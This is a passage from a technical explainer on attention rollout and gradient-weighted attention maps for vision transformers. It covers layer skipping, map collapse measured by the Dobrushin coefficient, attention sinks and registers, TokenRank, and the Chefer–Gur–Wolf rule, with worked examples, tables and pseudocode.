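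The paper tested GMAR on a ViT-Large fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes. Average drop is the mean percentage loss of confidence when the model receives only what the map highlights, and average increase is the percentage of images for which confidence rises. Insertion and deletion are the areas under the curves of the two perturbation tests. Grad-CAM, a general gradient-based method for image classifiers, is a second comparison.

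| | Average drop (lower is better) | Average increase (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 25.78 | 46.2 | 11.97 | 12.17 |
| GMAR, L1 | 23.93 | 56.1 | 12.15 | 10.62 |
| GMAR, L2 | 22.13 | 55.9 | 12.16 | 10.64 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.61 | 65.8 | 10.75 | 10.09 |

GMAR beats rollout on all four measures, but the gain on insertion is under 2%, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

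An independent test did not reproduce GMAR's advantage over rollout. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared saliency methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. They removed patches in steps of 5% by masking them inside the attention computation, and measured the area under the confidence curve for 116 test samples. On deletion, where lower is better, rollout scored 0.413, GMAR 0.445 with L1 and 0.447 with L2, and a random ranking 0.512. On insertion, where higher is better, rollout scored 0.565 and GMAR about 0.53. A second table gives GMAR a deletion score of 0.412 under the same masking, which would make it about equal to rollout.

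Poolpol and colleagues also averaged GMAR's maps over the three classes, and the deletion scores changed by no more than 0.001. This suggests that one number per head carries little information about the class. The test doesn't show that GMAR is worse than rollout, because their confidence intervals overlap and the classifier was only 57% accurate. But together the two studies give little reason to prefer GMAR to a plain mean.

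### Leaving out layers

InterpretDL and Towhee both let users start the rollout product at a later layer. Leaving out a layer is equivalent to setting its attention share to 0, which treats the layer as if it moved nothing between tokens. In the example, leaving out layer 1 changes the row of C to (0.6, 0.4, 0), so patch b's score falls from 0.28 to 0.

By default, Quadra uses only blocks 6, 7, 10 and 11, counting from 0, because using more puts a high load on the graphics processor, though its documentation says that using all blocks gives the best results. With four layers and equal mixing, paths with at most one attention step hold 31% of the weight, compared with 0.3% for all 12 layers. On a 24-layer model, the same default stops at the twelfth layer, so the map describes the CLS vector at that layer rather than the one the classifier receives.

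The main evidence for skipping early layers comes from Mehri and colleagues, who introduced two ways of combining layers called PLUS and SkipPLUS. PLUS applies an existing explanation method to the part of the network from layer l onward, treats the vectors entering that layer as the input, and adds up the maps for every l:

$$\text{PLUS} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} a(f_l, z_l).$$

Here f_l is the network from layer l to the output, z_l holds the vectors that enter it, and a is the explanation method. SkipPLUS uses only starting points in the second half of the network (layers 7 to 12 in a 12-layer model). For methods that produce one matrix per layer, the paper replaces rollout's product with this sum. With plain attention, this means adding the CLS rows of the separate layers. As rollout's attention share goes to 0, its ranking approaches the one given by the same sum over all layers, whereas SkipPLUS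 sums only over the second half.

Mehri and colleagues tested three models:

| Model | Layers | Images for perturbation tests |
|---|---|---|
| EVA Large, 14-pixel patches | 24 | 5,000 from ImageNet |
| ViT-Base, 8-pixel patches | 12 | 5,000 from ImageNet |
| ViT-Base, 16-pixel patches, trained on bone X-rays | 12 | 2,000 from the X-ray training set |

They measured accuracy and class probability under insertion and deletion, and dropped the removed patches from the input instead of painting them black. For the two ImageNet models, they also compared the maps with outlines of the objects in 5,000 images.

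They report that PLUS and SkipPLUS improved plain attention, GlobEnc, ALTI and DecompX, a successor to GlobEnc that carries each input token's contribution through the whole network. DecompX with SkipPLUS did best overall, except for insertion on EVA Large, where a gradient-based method combined with PLUS came first. The paper shows its scores only in radar charts, so the size of the gains is hard to judge.

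To check the cutoff, Mehri and colleagues varied the starting layer in steps of two, from 0 to 22 on EVA Large and from 0 to 10 on the smaller models. Either the first layer or the middle one was always close to the best choice. They ran this check with DecompX and with input gradients multiplied by the input, so it doesn't establish the best cutoff for attention maps. They also chose the midpoint after seeing such results, and the best cutoff may differ for models with a different depth or training method.

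SkipPLUS both skips the early layers and replaces rollout's product with a sum. Mehri and colleagues did not test a rollout product with its early layers removed, so their experiments don't justify simply starting rollout at the middle layer. Comparing PLUS with SkipPLUS isolates the effect of skipping, which depends on the method. For GlobEnc, they chose PLUS, which includes all the layers, as the best version, while for plain attention and ALTI they chose SkipPLUS. They also found that the choice of layers involves a trade-off between insertion and deletion, so tuning a cutoff on one test can worsen the results on the other.

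## What depth and special tokens do to the map

Each new layer in a rollout product replaces every row with a weighted average of the product's current rows. Averages differ less than the rows that go into them, so the rows become more alike as layers are added. In a deep model, the CLS row, which is the map, can end up almost identical to any patch's row. The weight in these rows often falls on special tokens, or on background patches that the model uses like special tokens.

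### The Dobrushin coefficient

The random walk behind rollout is a Markov chain with a different matrix at each step. The Dobrushin coefficient, a standard tool from the theory of such chains, measures how much the end of the walk still depends on its starting token. For a row-stochastic matrix P, it is half the largest L1 distance between two rows:

$$\kappa(P) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{i,k}\sum_j |P_{ij}-P_{kj}| = 1-\min_{i,k}\sum_j \min(P_{ij},P_{kj}).$$

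The second form is easier to interpret, because 1 − κ is the fraction of their weight that the two most different rows share. A coefficient of 0 means that all rows are equal, and 1 means that some pair of rows shares no weight.

As an example, take the CLS token C, an object patch a and a background patch b, with new attention weights that are the same in every layer:

- C: (0.2, 0.6, 0.2)
- a: (0.2, 0.2, 0.6)
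- b: (0.2, 0.2, 0.6)

Mixing in the identity with equal weight gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for C, (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) for a and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) for b. The rows of C and b are furthest apart, so κ = ½(0.5 + 0.2 + 0.7) = 0.7. Multiplying more of these layers together gives:

| Layers | Row of C | Row of b | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | (0.10, 0.10, 0.80) | 0.70 |
| 2 | (0.40, 0.37, 0.23) | (0.15, 0.17, 0.68) | 0.45 |
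| 4 | (0.25, 0.34, 0.41) | (0.19, 0.24, 0.57) | 0.16 |
| 12 | (0.20, 0.28, 0.52) | (0.20, 0.28, 0.52) | 0.001 |

In every layer, C gives patch a three times as much attention as patch b. But after four layers, b scores higher in C's map because the patches attend mostly to b. After 12 layers, C's map matches b's to two decimal places.

### What a collapsed map describes

*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* states the general result as a theorem. Let v be the average of all n rows of the rollout matrix R. Then

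$$\kappa(R) \;\le\; \max_i \sum_j |R_{ij}-v_j| \;\le\; 2\,\frac{n-1}{n}\,\kappa(R), \qquad v_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_{ij}.$$

If κ is small, every row is close to v, so the CLS row is nearly the same as any other. The CLS map then shows what all the tokens receive on average, and very little about what the CLS token in particular drew on.

The theorem doesn't determine v. The coefficient is 0 both when every entry of R is 1/n, which gives a flat map, and when every row has all its weight on the first token, which gives a map with a single bright spot. So a sharp heatmap isn't evidence that the rows have stayed distinct.

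Two rows can differ visibly even when the coefficient κ is small, because the scores are also small. A single entry can differ by as much as κ. With 256 patches, the average score is about 0.004, so κ = 0.01 would allow one patch to score much higher in the CLS row than in another row. The coefficient limits the total weight by which two rows can differ, but they can still rank the patches differently.

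The same paper measured the coefficient in transformers that predict a person's age from 72 blood and clinical measurements, with one token per measurement. The coefficient fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20, so the rollout matrix lost almost all its differences between tokens. The models' accuracy hardly changed, with R² (the share of variance explained) between 0.68 and 0.70 at every depth.

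Much of this decline comes from the way rollout combines layers. If all tokens within each layer had the same attention row, subtracting one row of the product from another would cancel the attention terms and leave only the part that followed the residual connection through all L layers. The coefficient would then be exactly 0.5^L, which is 0.125 for 3 layers and 0.00000095 for 20. The measured values are less than twice as large. With a residual weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the coefficient for 12 layers would be 0.07 instead of 0.0002, so the residual weight also determines how fast a map collapses.

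### Measurements in DINOv2

Rola computed the coefficient for three sizes of DINOv2 on 512 images, and compared it with an upper bound from *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*. The bound comes from two facts. Mixing in the identity gives a coefficient of at most ½(1 + κ(A)), and the coefficient of a product is at most the product of the coefficients. Together they give

$$\kappa(R) \;\le\; \prod_{l=1}^{L} \frac{1+\kappa(A_l)}{2}.$$

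| Model | Layers | κ of the averaged rollout | Mean bound for one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 12 | 0.093 | 0.44 |
| DINOv2-B | 12 | 0.075 | 0.36 |
| DINOv2-L | 24 | 0.0022 | 0.065 |

The bound is 5 to 30 times too large, but the single-layer estimate doesn't cause this gap. The estimate is exact if, for some pair of tokens whose attention rows differ the most, each token attends to itself at least as strongly as the other attends to it. Among the patch tokens, this condition held for all but 10 of 24,576 combinations of image and layer. In principle, the estimate can be far off. If two tokens attend only to each other, κ(A) is 1, but mixing in the identity makes both rows (0.5, 0.5), so the coefficient drops to 0.

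The bound is too high partly because multiplying the layers' estimates assumes that the worst case in each layer lines up with the worst case in the next, which rarely happens. In the three-token example, the estimate for each layer is exact, but the bound for 12 layers is 0.7^12, or 0.014, ten times the true value of 0.0014.

The other source is averaging over images. Rola averaged the 512 rollout matrices before computing the coefficient, which can only lower it, because row differences that vary from image to image partly cancel. In single layers of DINOv2-B, for example, the coefficient of the averaged attention matrix ranged from 0.19 to 0.78, while the median for individual images ranged from 0.43 to 0.94.

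The average coefficient of a single image's rollout must lie between the values in the table's two columns. For DINOv2-L, this means the two most different rows share at least 93.5% of their weight on average, so averaging alone does not explain the collapse. For the two smaller models, the range is too wide to tell how specific a single image's map is.

These figures appear to cover only patch tokens, so they could understate how distinctive the CLS row is. When Rola included the special tokens in single-layer attention matrices, a register or the CLS token belonged to the most different pair at about half the layers. Leaving that token out lowered the coefficient by as much as 0.16, while leaving out the most influential patch at the other layers lowered it by a few thousandths at most.

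### Why the network does not collapse too

As described earlier, DINOv2's patch vectors stay distinct, so the collapse occurs in the rollout model, not in the network. Theory about real attention layers helps explain the difference.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, studied attention layers stacked without residual connections or MLPs. They proved that, if the weights are not too large, the token vectors converge to one common vector, which is called rank collapse. This happens much faster than in an ordinary product of row-stochastic matrices. As the tokens become alike, so do their queries and keys, which makes the next layer's attention rows more alike and mixes the tokens even faster. According to Dong and colleagues, differences that would take about a dozen layers to shrink a thousandfold at an ordinary rate can shrink that much in two or three.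 Rollout doesn't have this feedback, because it takes its matrices from the intact network, where the tokens have stayed different.

They also found that residual connections are the main protection against collapse, that MLPs slow it down, and that normalization makes no difference. Rollout includes a residual connection but still collapses because it treats attention as adding the same kind of content that the residual connection carries. A token's own content therefore becomes a smaller and smaller share of the total. In a real layer, the value and output projections can write the attended content in other directions of the vector space, where it doesn't obscure the content already there.

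Dong and colleagues give an extreme case, a network with residual connections whose value matrices are all zero. Its attention layers add nothing, so the differences between tokens survive at any depth. The network still computes attention weights, and a rollout of those weights would blend the tokens layer after layer. The rollout matrix can therefore collapse completely even when the network doesn't mix tokens.

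### Attention sinks and high-norm patches

A few tokens often dominate the common row v. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of the attention whatever its content. The usual explanation is that softmax forces a head to put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant, and *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) describes the sink as a buffer for this surplus weight. In language encoders, the separator token is often a sink, and Rola cites a finding that it receives over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10.

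In vision transformers, sinks can form on ordinary patches. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced bright spots in attention maps to a small group of patches whose output vectors were about ten times as long as the rest. These made up 2.37% of patches in the largest DINOv2 model. They closely resembled their neighbours and often lay in uniform background, such as sky. Their vectors became distinctly longer around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training. The original DINO had no such patches. Among DINOv2 models, only the three largest sizes had them, but OpenCLIP and DeiT-III had them even at the Base size.

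To find out what these patches contain, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on single patch vectors:

| Prediction from one patch vector | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Class of the image, ImageNet | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Class of the image, aircraft models | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Class of the image, car models | 10.8% | 85.2% |

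The high-norm vectors had lost much of the information about their own patches but carried a lot about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the model detects redundant patches and reuses their positions to store global information.

A heatmap can therefore highlight a patch of sky whose pixels mattered little, for either of two reasons. The sink's value vector may be near zero, so attention to it has almost no effect. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found something close to this in models that combine images and text, where removing a visual sink changed the attention map but barely changed the answers. Alternatively, the position may store global information that the model does use, but that came from elsewhere in the picture.

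To remedy this, Darcet and colleagues trained models with registers, which do this job instead of the patches. A single register removed the visible artefacts, though they used four in most experiments. ImageNet classification accuracy changed slightly or not at all. An object-discovery method that relies on smooth features improved from 35.3 to 55.4 on one benchmark with DINOv2, but got slightly worse with OpenCLIP. To avoid retraining existing models, *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) proposes editing the activations of the neurons that create the high-norm patches.

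Registers make maps cleaner, but not necessarily more faithful. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* found that in large models, the global output depends mainly on information taken from the registers. A map of the CLS token's last-layer attention to the patches omits this contribution. Rollout can at least include it, since its paths can run from a patch through a register to the CLS token.

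### How a sink shows up in a combined map

The simplest case is a patch that attracts attention in every layer. If every token gives patch p a weight of at least w in each layer, then p's score in every row of a 12-layer rollout is at least w(1 − 0.5^12), which is almost w. With w = 0.05 and 197 tokens, p's score is at least about ten times the average in every token's map.

Many sinks appear only partway through the network. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) found that in CLIP ViT-L/14, the image encoder of a model that matches pictures with text, certain patches attend strongly to themselves and to the CLS token in layers 9 and 10, then become sinks in layers 11 to 13. In earlier layers, they are ordinary patches. Rollout then passes part of the weight a sink receives to the tokens it attended to in earlier layers, which is right if the sink's position stores information from other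 patches.

But the residual connection keeps some of the weight in place. Suppose a sink forms at patch p in layer 7 of a 12-layer ViT, and half of the CLS row's weight is at p when the walk from the top reaches layer 6. With a residual weight of 0.5, at least half of that weight stays at p in each of the six remaining layers, so p's final score is at least 0.5 × 0.5^6, or 0.008, about one and a half times the average. With a residual weight of 0.8 and the same starting share, the minimum is 0.13, or 26 times the average. A residual weight closer to the measured values can therefore make these artefacts brighter, because the method assigns p's pixels credit for content that the model has since replaced. A high discard ratio probably also makes them brighter, since the weights on a sink are among those it keeps.

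*ASAP* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the effect to speed up vision transformers. It merges background patches, which it finds with a matrix much like rollout. It multiplies the layers' matrices in the opposite order from rollout, so the deepest layer is the last step of the walk and weight collects on the sink instead of spreading out again. It stops at the first layer where some patch's column sum exceeds a threshold, usually layer 8 or 9 of 12 in DeiT classifiers. It then takes the highest-scoring patch in the CLS row to be the sink.

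An ordinary heatmap of the same row would show that patch as the most relevant. Yet when Lee and colleagues merged the patches with similar rows into a single token, DeiT-Base's accuracy fell only from 81.80% to 81.68%. Choosing a random patch as the starting point reduced accuracy to 77.64%. The result also suggests that a rollout product multiplied in the wrong order will tend to highlight sinks.

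The sink can also form on the object itself. It did so in the tenth of ImageNet pictures with the least background, where merging lowered accuracy by 0.56 percentage points, compared with 0.14 over all pictures in the same evaluation. The location of a bright spot alone is therefore not enough to tell whether it is a sink.

For text, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, found that rollout puts nearly all its weight on a few unimportant tokens, such as the marker at the start of the text, and looks much the same for different texts. They split the product by the number of attention steps in each path. Sinks were weakest in the one-step part and grew stronger with more steps. (In decoders, the causal mask adds to the effect.)

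They then trained an image classifier on maps from several language models to recognize which text a map came from, and tested it on maps from a model it had not seen. With Qwen2-1.5B as the unseen model, the classifier identified the text from 27.9% of the full rollout maps, but from 52.6%, 67.1% and 76.5% of the maps restricted to one, two and three attention steps. The test measures how much the maps reveal about the text and how similar they are across models. It doesn't measure faithfulness, but a map that barely depends on the text can't explain much about a prediction.

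### TokenRank and the common row

Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025), in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, compute a common row on purpose. They treat a single attention matrix as a Markov chain that repeats the same step indefinitely. The share of time the walk spends at each token settles to a stationary vector π, which satisfies

$$\pi A = \pi.$$

They call this vector TokenRank, after Google's PageRank, which ranks web pages in the same way. To guarantee that the vector is unique, they first mix A with a small uniform matrix, as PageRank does. For the three-token example, TokenRank is (0.20, 0.28, 0.52), the same row that the 12-layer rollout converged to.

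Mixing the identity into A doesn't change π, because π(0.5A + 0.5I) = 0.5π + 0.5π = π. It only slows convergence, so TokenRank doesn't require choosing a residual weight. The speed of convergence depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of A, which Erel and colleagues also use to weight heads. They take slow convergence as a sign that a head contains more information, because its chain keeps groups of tokens apart for longer.

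The column sum of A is a simpler measure of the attention each token receives, equivalent to taking one step from a uniform start. TokenRank also accounts for how much attention the attending tokens themselves receive. To compare the two, Erel and colleagues removed the top-ranked patches by setting their columns in the attention matrices to zero, then measured the area under the accuracy curve on 5,000 images. A smaller area means accuracy fell faster.

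| Ranking | ViT | CLIP | DINO | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS row | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Column sum | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| TokenRank | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

TokenRank did best in all four families, but the test suits it because zeroing a column hides a patch from every token, not just the CLS token. The test shows that patches with high stationary weight matter to the network's processing, but it doesn't show which pixels support a prediction. Erel and colleagues kept the CLS tokens and registers because removing them caused a massive drop in performance, which shows that vision transformers depend on these special tokens.

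### Checks for a finished map

A few lines of code can check whether depth or special tokens dominate a map. The check needs the full matrix R, so the row version of rollout, which takes less computation, is not enough.

```
maps = R[:, patches]                        # one map per starting token
cls  = maps[CLS]
v    = maps[patches].mean(axis=0)           # average map of the patches

same    = rank_correlation(cls, v)
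kappa   = max(0.5 * abs(R[i] - R[k]).sum() for i, k in all_pairs)
special = 1 - cls.sum()                     # weight outside the patches
last    = rank_correlation(cls, A_last[CLS, patches])
```

The first comparison is the most informative. If the CLS map ranks the patches almost exactly as the average patch map does, a caption shouldn't say that the CLS map shows what CLS drew on. Plotting the rows of two or three patches from different parts of the picture next to the CLS map lets readers see how similar they are. Subtracting v from the CLS row shows what is specific to CLS. In the four-layer version of the example, the difference is +0.07 for patch a and −0.13 for patch b, which restores the order of C's own attention. The difference map needs the same faithfulness tests as any other map.

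The coefficient should be computed for each image, since the value for an averaged matrix can be much lower. For 197 tokens, this means comparing 19,306 pairs of rows, which takes little time. Repeating the calculation with only the patch rows is also useful, because a sharp drop in the coefficient means that a special token was responsible for most of the difference.

The third number is the share of the CLS row's weight that falls on the CLS token and the registers. If it is 0.7, the heatmap shows only the remaining 30%.

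If rollout correlates weakly with last-layer attention, it may have picked up indirect routes, or the common row may have replaced the CLS token's own attention pattern. The first comparison helps to tell these apart, because the map will also agree closely with v only in the second case. If both maps have bright spots on the same background patches, a sink is a likely cause.

To confirm a sink, one can check whether the bright spots coincide with patches whose output vectors are unusually long before the final normalization. A histogram is better than a fixed percentile for identifying unusual lengths. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) labels the top 2% of lengths as outliers, which finds outliers in every model, even those whose lengths form a single smooth cluster. If the long vectors do form a separate group, one can measure their effect on the map by their share of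 its total score.

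## Weighting attention by gradients to explain one class

A rollout map is the same for every class, and an attention sink can dominate it even when the prediction hardly depends on that patch. Gradients help with both problems. The gradient of a class score with respect to an attention weight measures how fast the score would change if that weight rose slightly. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives a map for one chosen class, in which links that barely affect that class's score contribute little.

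The best-known method of this kind, which other papers call TransMM or CheferCAM, comes from a 2021 paper by Chefer, Gur and Wolf. The paper also covers cross-attention between text and images, but a plain ViT or BERT needs only the self-attention rule.

### The update rule

Let y_t be the score of the class to explain. In each layer, the method multiplies every head's attention matrix entry by entry (⊙) by the gradient of y_t, sets negative products to zero (the superscript +), and averages the heads. It then updates a relevance matrix R, which starts as the identity, from the first layer to the last:

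$$\bar A_l = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial A_l^{(h)}}\odot A_l^{(h)}\Big)^{+}, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar A_l R.$$

Since R + ĀR = (I + Ā)R, the final matrix is

$$R = (I+\bar A_L)(I+\bar A_{L-1})\cdots(I+\bar A_1).$$

This rule is rollout in its unhalved form, I + A, with a class-dependent matrix in place of the averaged attention. The map is again the CLS row. The rule keeps a separate gradient for every pair of tokens, whereas *GMAR* reduces each head's gradients to a single number.

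Suppose the CLS token attends only to patches a and b, through two heads:

| | Patch a | Patch b |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1: attention | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Head 1: gradient | −0.5 | 0 |
| Head 1: product | −0.4 | 0 |
| Head 2: attention | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Head 2: gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Head 2: product | 0 | 0.4 |
| **Mean attention** | **0.7** | **0.3** |
| **Mean of clipped products** | **0** | **0.2** |

Averaging attention across the heads gives patch a more weight than patch b. Weighting by gradients gives a 0 and b 0.2, because head 1's attention to a lowers the class score and head 2's attention to a doesn't affect it. Starting from the identity matrix, one update gives the CLS token the row (1, 0, 0.2).

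The code needs one backward pass in addition to the forward pass:

```
y[target].backward()                     # gradient of one class score
R = identity(n)
for A, G in zip(attention, gradients):   # both from first layer to last
    W = maximum(G * A, 0).mean(heads)    # clip, then average the heads
    R = R + W @ R
scores = R[CLS, num_special:]
```

By default, PyTorch discards the gradients of intermediate results. Keeping them doubles the memory used for the attention matrices. The backward pass reaches the last layer first, so a program that appends gradients to a list as they arrive must reverse the list. Otherwise, in a 12-layer model, it will pair layer 1's attention with layer 12's gradients. This mistake causes no error message because all the matrices have the same shape.

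### Why the scale of the score matters

The rule does not require the rows to sum to 1. In the example, the row of C sums to 1.2, of which attention contributes 0.2, or 17%. That happens to be close to the attention shares measured in trained models, but here the share depends on the size of the gradients, and therefore on the units of the class score.

The units can even change the ranking of patches. In a two-layer example, suppose the only non-zero entries of Ā are 0.2 from C to b in layer 2 and 0.2 from b to a in layer 1. The CLS row then gives patch b a score of 0.2 and patch a a score of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the classifier's weights were ten times as large, the model would still predict the same class, but both entries would be 2, so patch b would score 2 and patch a would score 2 × 2 = 4.

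This is because each additional attention step multiplies in another gradient. Small gradients bring the map close to a sum of the layers' CLS rows, and large ones give more weight to long indirect paths. The scale matters because there is often more than one candidate for the score. CLIP, for instance, multiplies the similarity between a picture and a text by a learned factor of about 100 before its softmax, and a user could explain the similarity before or after this scaling. To check the effect, one can multiply all the gradients by 0.1 and by 10 and see whether the top patches stay the same.

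Multiplying the layers also counts some effects twice. The gradient for a link from patch i to patch j in layer 1 already accounts for everything that later layers do with patch i's vector, but the product weights the link again by those layers' attention to patch i.

### What the gradient measures

An attention weight affects the rest of the network only through the vector u_i that the attention part of the layer produces for the receiving token. In the notation of the ViT layer given earlier, the chain rule therefore gives

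$$\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial A^{(h)}_{ij}} = \frac{\partial y_t}{\partial u_i}\cdot \big(\mathrm{LN}(z_j)\,W_V^{(h)}W_O^{(h)}\big).$$

The first factor is the direction in which a change to u_i would raise the class score fastest. The second is the vector that token j supplies through head h, which rollout leaves out. A token's gradient is small if its projected vector is short or points in a direction that doesn't matter for the class, even if its attention weight is large. In the last layer, only the CLS token's vector reaches the classifier, so every other row of gradients is zero.

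The supplement to *LeGrad* (2025), a related method, justifies using these gradients with a first-order approximation. If the attention matrix changes by a small amount ΔA, the score changes by about the sum of the entries of ΔA, each multiplied by the gradient for that weight. By the same approximation, setting one weight to zero would lower the score by the weight times its gradient, which is the product in the 2021 rule. In the example, deleting head 2's link to b would lower the score by about 0.4.

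The approximation assumes that one weight changes while the others in its row stay fixed. This can't happen under softmax, because each row has to sum to 1. If a head gives 0.5 to each of two patches with gradients of 1 and 3, both products are positive, but moving attention from the second patch to the first would lower the score. The product also misses a patch's influence on where that layer attends, because it measures only the effect of a weight and not what made the weight high.

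Eshghi and colleagues list the general weaknesses of gradients: they measure local sensitivity rather than causal contribution, and they can vanish, saturate or become noisy in shallow layers. Gradients taken from the predicted probability saturate when that probability is close to 1. With two classes, the slope of the probability is 0.25 when the prediction is 50% and about 0.001 when it is 99.9%. Using the score before the final softmax avoids this problem, but signals inside the network can still saturate. If either of two patches is enough to bring an internal signal to its maximum, a small change to one of them has no effect, and both can get a gradient near zero.

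### Clipping the negative products

The clipping step comes from the relevance method that Chefer and colleagues published in 2020. They keep only positive products so that the matrices resemble positive relevance. The 2021 rule uses the same step.

Clipping also prevents two negative products from multiplying into a positive one when layers are combined. If a link in layer 2 has a product of −0.4 and the next link on the path has −0.5, both lower the class score, but without clipping the path through them would count as +0.2.

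With clipping, a score of 0 can mean either that a patch is irrelevant or that it counts against the class. Clipping before averaging can also give a positive score to a patch that counts against the class. Suppose head 2's gradient for patch a in the example were 0.5 instead of 0. The products for a would be −0.4 and 0.3, so overall a lowers the class score. The rule discards the −0.4 and gives a a score of 0.15, close to b's 0.2. A patch whose products cancel exactly across two heads would also get a positive score. Averaging first and clipping afterwards avoids both errors, at least within a layer.

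The *LeGrad* supplement tests clipping by multiplying negative gradients by a factor between 0 (full clipping) and 1 (none). In a ViT-Large trained on pictures and captions, the results got steadily worse as the factor rose. The area under the accuracy curve rose from 15.2 to 16.8 when the most relevant regions were removed first (lower is better) and fell from 54.5 to 52.0 when the least relevant were removed first (higher is better). This is good evidence for clipping in LeGrad, which averages gradients without multiplying them by attention, but it doesn't show that the 2021 rule needs clipping too.

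BiCAM, which Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, introduced, keeps the signs. For each layer, it scores patch j by

$$m_j = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \big(v_j^{(h)}\cdot w^{(h)}\big)\,\alpha_j^{(h)}.$$

Here v is the patch's value vector, w is the gradient of the class score with respect to the head's output for the CLS token, and α is the CLS token's attention to the patch. BiCAM divides the attention scores by 2 before the softmax that produces α, which makes the attention less peaked. It then sums over the last two thirds of the layers, or 8 of 12 in ViT-Base.

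By the chain rule, v · w is the gradient with respect to the attention weight, so apart from the softened attention, BiCAM computes the same products for the CLS row as the 2021 rule, without the clipping. In the example, without softening, a gets −0.4 and b gets +0.4. Because BiCAM adds the layers instead of multiplying them, two negatives can't make a positive. The disadvantage is that BiCAM credits a patch's position with whatever its vector contains at that layer, and doesn't trace that content back to the input as a product does.

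Su and Luo point out that a negative value means the score would fall under a very small change in that direction, and doesn't show what would happen without the patch. They also acknowledge that BiCAM inherits noise from gradients. In their tests, BiCAM was slightly more faithful than AGCAM, which clips values, but the two methods also differ in several ways besides clipping. A colour scale centred on zero is better for plotting a signed map, because min-max scaling moves the boundary between support and opposition.

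### Results for the 2021 rule on ViT-Base

Chefer, Gur and Wolf tested their rule on the 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels in order of relevance and measured the area under the accuracy curve, in percent. The 2020 method in the table uses LRP scores where the 2021 rule uses attention weights, but is otherwise the same.

| | Raw attention | Rollout | Grad-CAM | 2020 method | 2021 rule |
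|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least relevant first, predicted class (higher is better) | 45.55 | 53.10 | 41.52 | 54.16 | 54.61 |
| Least relevant first, true class | 45.55 | 53.10 | 42.02 | 55.04 | 55.67 |
| Most relevant first, predicted class (lower is better) | 23.99 | 20.05 | 34.06 | 17.03 | 17.32 |
| Most relevant first, true class | 23.99 | 20.05 | 33.56 | 16.04 | 16.72 |

For the predicted class, the 2021 rule beats rollout by 1.5 points in one direction and 2.7 in the other. It performs about as well as the 2020 method, though it is slightly worse at identifying what the prediction depends on and slightly better at identifying what it doesn't. The paper concludes that LRP is unnecessary here, which is reasonable because the newer rule is much simpler to implement.

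Grad-CAM, the 2020 method and the 2021 rule all improve when they explain the true class. The paper takes the 2021 rule's improvement as a sign that its maps depend on the class. However, explaining the true class also gives a method the correct label, and the test measures accuracy against that same label, so some improvement is expected.

An ablation of the 2020 method shows roughly what each component contributes. Without gradients, its score for removing the most relevant pixels first rose from 17.03 to 18.23, and its score for removing the least relevant first fell from 54.16 to 52.88. With gradients but only the last layer, the scores were 18.01 and 52.43. Raw attention from the same layer did much worse, at 23.99 and 45.55. So most of the improvement over raw attention came from weighting the matrix, and combining the layers added one to two points.

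### Other ways to combine gradients with attention

**Grad-CAM** comes from convolutional networks, where it weights each feature map by its average gradient, adds up the maps and sets negative values to zero. It doesn't work on the final patch vectors of a ViT, because the classifier uses only the CLS token and the patch vectors' gradients are therefore all zero. Chefer and colleagues instead treat the CLS row of each head in the last attention layer as a feature map. In the example, the average gradients are −0.25 for head 1 and 0.5 for head 2, which gives a score of 0.10 for a and 0.15 for b. The averaging spreads head 2's gradient over both patches, so a gets a positive score even though increasing any head's attention to it wouldn't raise the class score. This may partly explain why Grad-CAM did worse than raw attention in the table above.

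For ViTs, the name "Grad-CAM" covers more than one method. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) uses "GradCAM" for the version that uses the token vectors of an intermediate layer (layer 8 in ViT-Base) and "AttentionCAM" for the version on the last attention layer. A paper that reports Grad-CAM results for a ViT should state which layer and feature maps it used.

**Gradient attention rollout** is a class-specific extension of rollout from Gildenblat's *Explainability for Vision Transformers (in PyTorch)*. It multiplies attention by gradients, but averages the heads before clipping, then applies the discard ratio and normalizes the rows. Quadra's version has a default discard ratio of 0.9, the same as its plain rollout. In the last layer of ViT-Base, at most 197 of the 38,809 products are non-zero, so discarding the lowest 90% removes only zeros, but earlier layers can lose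 non-zero entries. The method is used in medical imaging, where Barekatain and Glocker's *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) tests it alongside Grad-CAM on four types of vision transformer.

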